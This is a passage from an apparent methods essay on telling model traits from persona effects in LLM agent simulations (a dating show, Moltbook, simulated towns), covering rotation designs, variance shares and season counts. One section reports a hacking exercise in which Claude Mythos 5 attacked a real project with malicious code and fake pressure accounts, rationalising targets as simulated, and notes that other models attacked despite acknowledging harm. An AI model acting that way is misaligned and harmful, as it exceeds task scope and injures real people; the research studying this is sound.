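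Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing about the Assistant. A novelist who understood a villain's anger differently would write the villain's next line differently, but the anger would still belong to the villain. Similarly, steering can show that a representation of hostility made an agent betray its partner without showing whether the hostility belonged to the model or to a character. Internal evidence alone therefore doesn't refute the role-play account. It would help to know whether the same activity appears, with the same effect, when the model plays another character. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that their findings don't imply that the model feels anything.

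### Does the model behave badly because it thinks nothing is real?

A model might betray a partner in a simulation because it believes nobody will be hurt. The most direct evidence about this comes from a cybersecurity test, not a social game. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the exercise. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). It had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it thought they were part of the exercise.

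In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by restarting the task just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. A simulator supplied the results of all the model's actions, so the replays could not harm anyone.

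After about four additions indicating that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. Yet it went on with the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Also adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs.

The model may not have believed the information, since the replays really were simulated. But when asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that didn't support its answer, and every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that its function is to let the model finish its task. If they are right, a model's remark that "this is only a simulation" may be an excuse for what it was going to do anyway.

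The result may not apply to dating or bargaining, where the model has no difficult technical task to finish. A designer could test this by telling the agents in half the runs that their partners are real people. Asking the agents afterwards whether this mattered would not be enough, because six of the seven models in the replays, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

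## How to test whether a pattern belongs to the model

ChatGPT and Claude became a couple in the only season of NetMind's dating show. To find out whether the match had anything to do with the models, a researcher would have to run new seasons. Before the first one, the researcher should write down a prediction, such as "ChatGPT and Claude will finish as a couple in at least five of ten seasons." The original season suggested the prediction, so it can't count as evidence for it.

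The new seasons should vary everything irrelevant to the claim. Most of the steps in the table rule out a rival explanation if the couple still forms.

| Step | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Rotate the models through one set of personas | Two characters suit each other, whoever plays them |
| Give contestants new, neutral aliases each season | The models react to a brand name |
| Shuffle the speaking order and the lists of candidates | A contestant wins by coming first |
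| Use several wordings written in advance | One wording produces the match |
| Reverse an instruction, for example by telling contestants to put safety before attraction | The models are obeying that instruction |
| Rerun some seasons with nothing changed | The match is luck |
| Ask separate copies what the study is about | The models are acting out a result they have read about |
| Move ChatGPT's recorded lines to another contestant and replay Claude's choice | Claude is responding to one good line |

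One test asks separate copies of the model what the researcher is looking for. Unlike the other tests, it is evidence against the rival explanation it addresses only if the copies can't answer correctly.

### Rotating the models

On the original show, each model wrote its own introduction card, so nobody could tell whether a pattern came from the model or from its persona. A researcher can separate the two by writing seven personas and rotating the models through them. In the simplest rotation, each model takes the next persona every season, so it has played all seven after seven seasons.

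That is enough for a claim about one model but not for a claim about a couple. If Claude starts one place after ChatGPT on the list of personas, it stays one place after ChatGPT in every season. The two models then play only seven of the 42 possible combinations of two characters. To cover all 42, the researcher can number the models and personas from 0 to 6 and have model $i$ play persona

$$mi + s \pmod 7,$$

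which is the remainder after dividing $mi + s$ by 7. With $m = 3$ and $s = 2$, for example, model 0 plays persona 2 and model 1 plays persona 5. Letting $m$ run from 1 to 6 and $s$ from 0 to 6 gives 42 seasons, in which any two models play every combination exactly once. A researcher who can afford only ten seasons could draw ten of the 42 at random.

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network using personas from real Moltbook accounts. They divided the personas among up to four open models at a time, then swapped which model ran each persona. The prompts never named the model. The same persona received 11.5 comments per post when it ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Mistral's Magistral Small.

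The size and direction of such an effect can depend on the platform's rules. Roytburg and Ippolito stopped a model's agents from posting whenever they had written well over their share of the posts. When they switched this rule off, GLM-4 wrote at least 74 per cent of the posts. In one mixture of three models, gpt-oss went from receiving 27 per cent more comments than random mixing would predict to 52 per cent fewer. The finding that gpt-oss attracts comments therefore applies when every model gets roughly equal space. A dating show needs a similar limit, because a contestant that sends twice as many messages may collect more invitations just by being noticed.

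The wordings should differ about as much as prompts written by two different researchers. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now", found no credible difference, and used one prompt for the remaining analyses. That is a very mild test, because Ye and colleagues changed cooperation by tens of percentage points when they turned a paragraph into a list. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of psychological questionnaires for language models, used 3,125 versions of the prompt for every model and question. For a dating show, five wordings with different layouts would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the researcher writes them all before the first season and reports the results for each.

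### How much of the variation comes from the model?

The same seasons could also show whether the models differ in their taste for steady partners. Suppose each contestant scores the others from 0 to 10, and the researcher subtracts its average score for unreliable candidates from its average score for reliable ones. This margin will differ between models, personas and wordings, and between identical reruns. If $V$ is the variance from each source (the average squared distance from the mean), then

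$$\text{model share} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{persona}} + V_{\text{wording}} + V_{\text{residual}}}$$

In an invented example, the variance is 0.3 for the model, 1.2 for the persona, 0.2 for the wording and 0.3 for the residual, which totals 2.0. The model accounts for 15 per cent of the variance and the persona for 60 per cent. These shares exaggerate the contrast because variance is measured in squared units. The persona's share is four times the model's, but a typical difference between personas, measured in points, is only twice as large as one between models.

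The model's share also depends on what else the researcher varied. If the seven personas had been much more alike, with a variance of 0.1, the model's share would have been 0.3/0.9, or 33 per cent, even with the same models.

Published studies give very different shares. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with weak, moderate or strong signs of ADHD, using three versions of the prompt and 50 runs per condition. Each model filled in an ADHD questionnaire in character and described a working day. Three of the seven models then rated all the descriptions, including their own, for signs of ADHD. The table compares the study's results with those of Roytburg and Ippolito, who did not vary the prompt's wording.

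| Outcome | Model | Persona | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD questionnaire (Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues) | 0.3% | 92.3% | 0.5% |
| ADHD as rated by three of the seven models (same study) | 2.6% | 89.5% | 0.6% |
| Comments per post, two models (Roytburg and Ippolito) | 10.2% | 8.6% | – |
| Comments per post, three models (same study) | 15.6% | 7.0% | – |
| Comments per post, four models (same study) | 31.7% | 5.6% | – |

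The persona's 92 per cent is unsurprising, because the persona specified how severe the model's symptoms were and the questionnaire covered those same symptoms. The figure mostly measures how well models follow a description. The Moltbook personas didn't specify how many comments to attract, which left more room for the models to differ. A dating persona that includes "you want someone steady" would give a result like the questionnaire's, while one that includes only a job and a home town might give a result like Moltbook's.

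In the runs with four models, the persona may have had no effect on comments. There were 43 personas and 838 observations, so randomly shuffled persona labels would explain about 5 per cent of the variance (42/837), close to the 5.6 per cent in the table. When Roytburg and Ippolito used the personas to predict comments for agents they had held back, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. The model's share of the variance stayed at 32 per cent in the same test.

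They conclude that the model matters more as the number of models grows. Part of this increase probably comes from which models took part. The runs with four models always included both gpt-oss, the most popular, and Magistral, usually the least popular. Only one in ten possible pairs contains both, so the runs with two models had, on average, a smaller difference between models to detect.

The wording of a prompt can also have a large effect on some personas even when its overall share is small. In the ADHD study, describing the moderate character with numerical ratings gave an average questionnaire score of 15.1 out of 36, compared with 21.1 for ordinary prose. For the severe character, the ratings gave the higher score, 30.1 compared with 28.2. These shifts partly cancel out when averaged over the characters, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' formula has no term for wording that affects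 different personas differently.

Statisticians call such a combined effect an interaction. Suppose ChatGPT prefers steady partners when it plays a nurse and exciting ones when it plays a sailor, while Claude does the reverse. Both models average out to no preference, so the model's share is zero, but the models clearly differ. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, the model alone accounted for 44.8 per cent of the variance in average cooperation. Interactions between the model and the size of the payoffs accounted for another 19.1 per cent, and those between the model and the language for 18.0. Nearly half of what distinguished the models therefore depended on the setting. (These are shares of the variance between averages, which removes most of the chance variation and makes every share look larger than it would for single games.)

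Seven models are too few to estimate the variance between models precisely. If the estimate is 0.3, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.12 to 1.46. With the other variances held fixed, the model's share of the total could be from 7 to 46 per cent. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far models encourage one-sided emotional attachment, had the same problem with only four characters. The character accounted for just 3.1 per cent of the random variance, but its standard deviation was about 20 per cent of the residual standard deviation, above the 15 per cent limit set in advance for calling the effect negligible. *CoMPASS* therefore reports a minor effect rather than none.

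### How many seasons?

Suppose every season ends with three couples. Seven players make 21 possible pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely, a given pair forms with probability 3/21, or one time in seven. The probability that it forms in at least five of ten independent seasons is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^k \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{10-k} \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8 per cent. If the researcher named ChatGPT and Claude in advance and they manage it, luck is a poor explanation.

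If the researcher named no pair in advance, any of the 21 pairs could have been reported as the finding. The probability that at least one of them forms in five or more of the ten seasons is at most 21 × 0.8 per cent, or about 17 per cent. Five seasons is therefore weak evidence for a pair noticed afterwards, though it is good evidence for one named in advance. A pair that nobody had named would need to form in six seasons, which lowers the upper limit to about 2 per cent.

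The figure of one in seven assumes that no contestant is more popular than another. If ChatGPT and Claude are so popular that neither ever ends up alone, they will pair with each other one time in five even without any preference for each other. The probability of at least five matches in ten seasons then rises to 3.3 per cent. The researcher should also compare how often each model pairs with the other contestants.

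Ten seasons could easily miss a real attraction, because a couple with a 50 per cent chance of forming each season will form in at least five of the ten only 62 per cent of the time. With 20 seasons and a threshold of eight, the researcher would detect such a couple 87 per cent of the time, and a named pair would reach the threshold by luck 0.4 per cent of the time. Each season also has to start afresh. If the models kept notes from one season to the next, as they did in OpenRouter's battle royale, an early match could cause later ones.

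### From games to towns

Even if the same couple forms after all these changes, the evidence still comes only from a dating show, and a broader claim about a model's character needs evidence from another setting. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that such a pattern would carry over. It kept the structure of the decisions the same and changed the story around them. The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona did. A classifier used to recognise personas from one story to the next was right 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

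That result is about personas, but a model's own habits might carry over better. Three models appear in both Affonso's games and the simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of rounds in which each model cooperated.

| Model | All rounds | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Crimes in its town | Crimes per 100 actions |
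|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 683 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.4 |

Cooperation in the games did not reliably predict good conduct in the towns. GPT-5 Mini cooperated least, yet its town had only two crimes, while Gemini cooperated nine times as often and its town had 683. Claude did cooperate more than Gemini and had less crime, but the gap in their cooperation may be smaller than it looks because Claude's opponents cooperated more. Claude met only fixed programs in the games, while Gemini also played other models. Against opponents who cooperated half the time, the response rates in the table imply that Claude would cooperate about 48 per cent of the time, Gemini 42 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 7 per cent.

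GPT-5 Mini's apparent selfishness in the games and law-abiding behavior in the town don't necessarily mean that the models' dispositions are unstable. Defecting is a legal move that earns more points in that round, whereas the town's rules prohibited theft and arson. The games also forced a choice in every round, while a resident of the town could keep a clean record by doing nothing.

GPT-5 Mini's residents did very little. They cast no votes, declared a relationship in only about one of the 90 possible cases, and all died within a week. If the crime count and the crime rate in the table refer to the same acts, the residents took only about 500 actions, compared with about 13,000 in Gemini's town. Inactivity doesn't fully explain their low crime count, because 500 actions at Gemini's rate would have included about 27 crimes. But a model that does little to help or harm others could plausibly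 score low on both cooperation and crime.

Giving credits to a neighbour resembles cooperation in the games more than obeying the law does. Akkil and colleagues found that Gemini's residents each gave away 1.40 credits per day, compared with 0.81 for Claude's. They didn't report a figure for GPT-5 Mini because its residents had died. Generosity and lawfulness therefore didn't go together even within the towns, so it isn't surprising that a game score failed to predict crime.

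Claude and Gemini could have followed similar rules in both settings. In the games, both usually returned cooperation and almost never forgave a defection. Residents following such a rule would commit no crimes if nobody harmed anyone first, but a first attack could start a feud that lasted two weeks. One could check this in the published logs by counting how many of Gemini's crimes were against residents who had recently harmed the offender.

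Three models are too few to tell a real match between games and towns from chance. There are six ways to rank them, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. The two rankings differ by one swap, between Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, and half of all possible rankings would match at least that well. Grok can't be added as a fourth model because Affonso didn't test it. With five models, a perfect match would occur by chance only one time in 120.

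The comparison counts against a strict rule that a less cooperative model will always commit more crimes. GPT-5 Mini is a counterexample if its town was typical, and Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs kept the same overall character. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the models' dispositions are unstable, because showing that would require measuring the same tendency twice.

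*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* takes a more direct approach by using models' behaviour in games to predict how well they work in teams. The towns could include a similar test. Each day, two neighbours could privately decide whether to share credits, with the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma. Before the town opens, the researcher could use each model's behaviour in the games to predict how often it will share.
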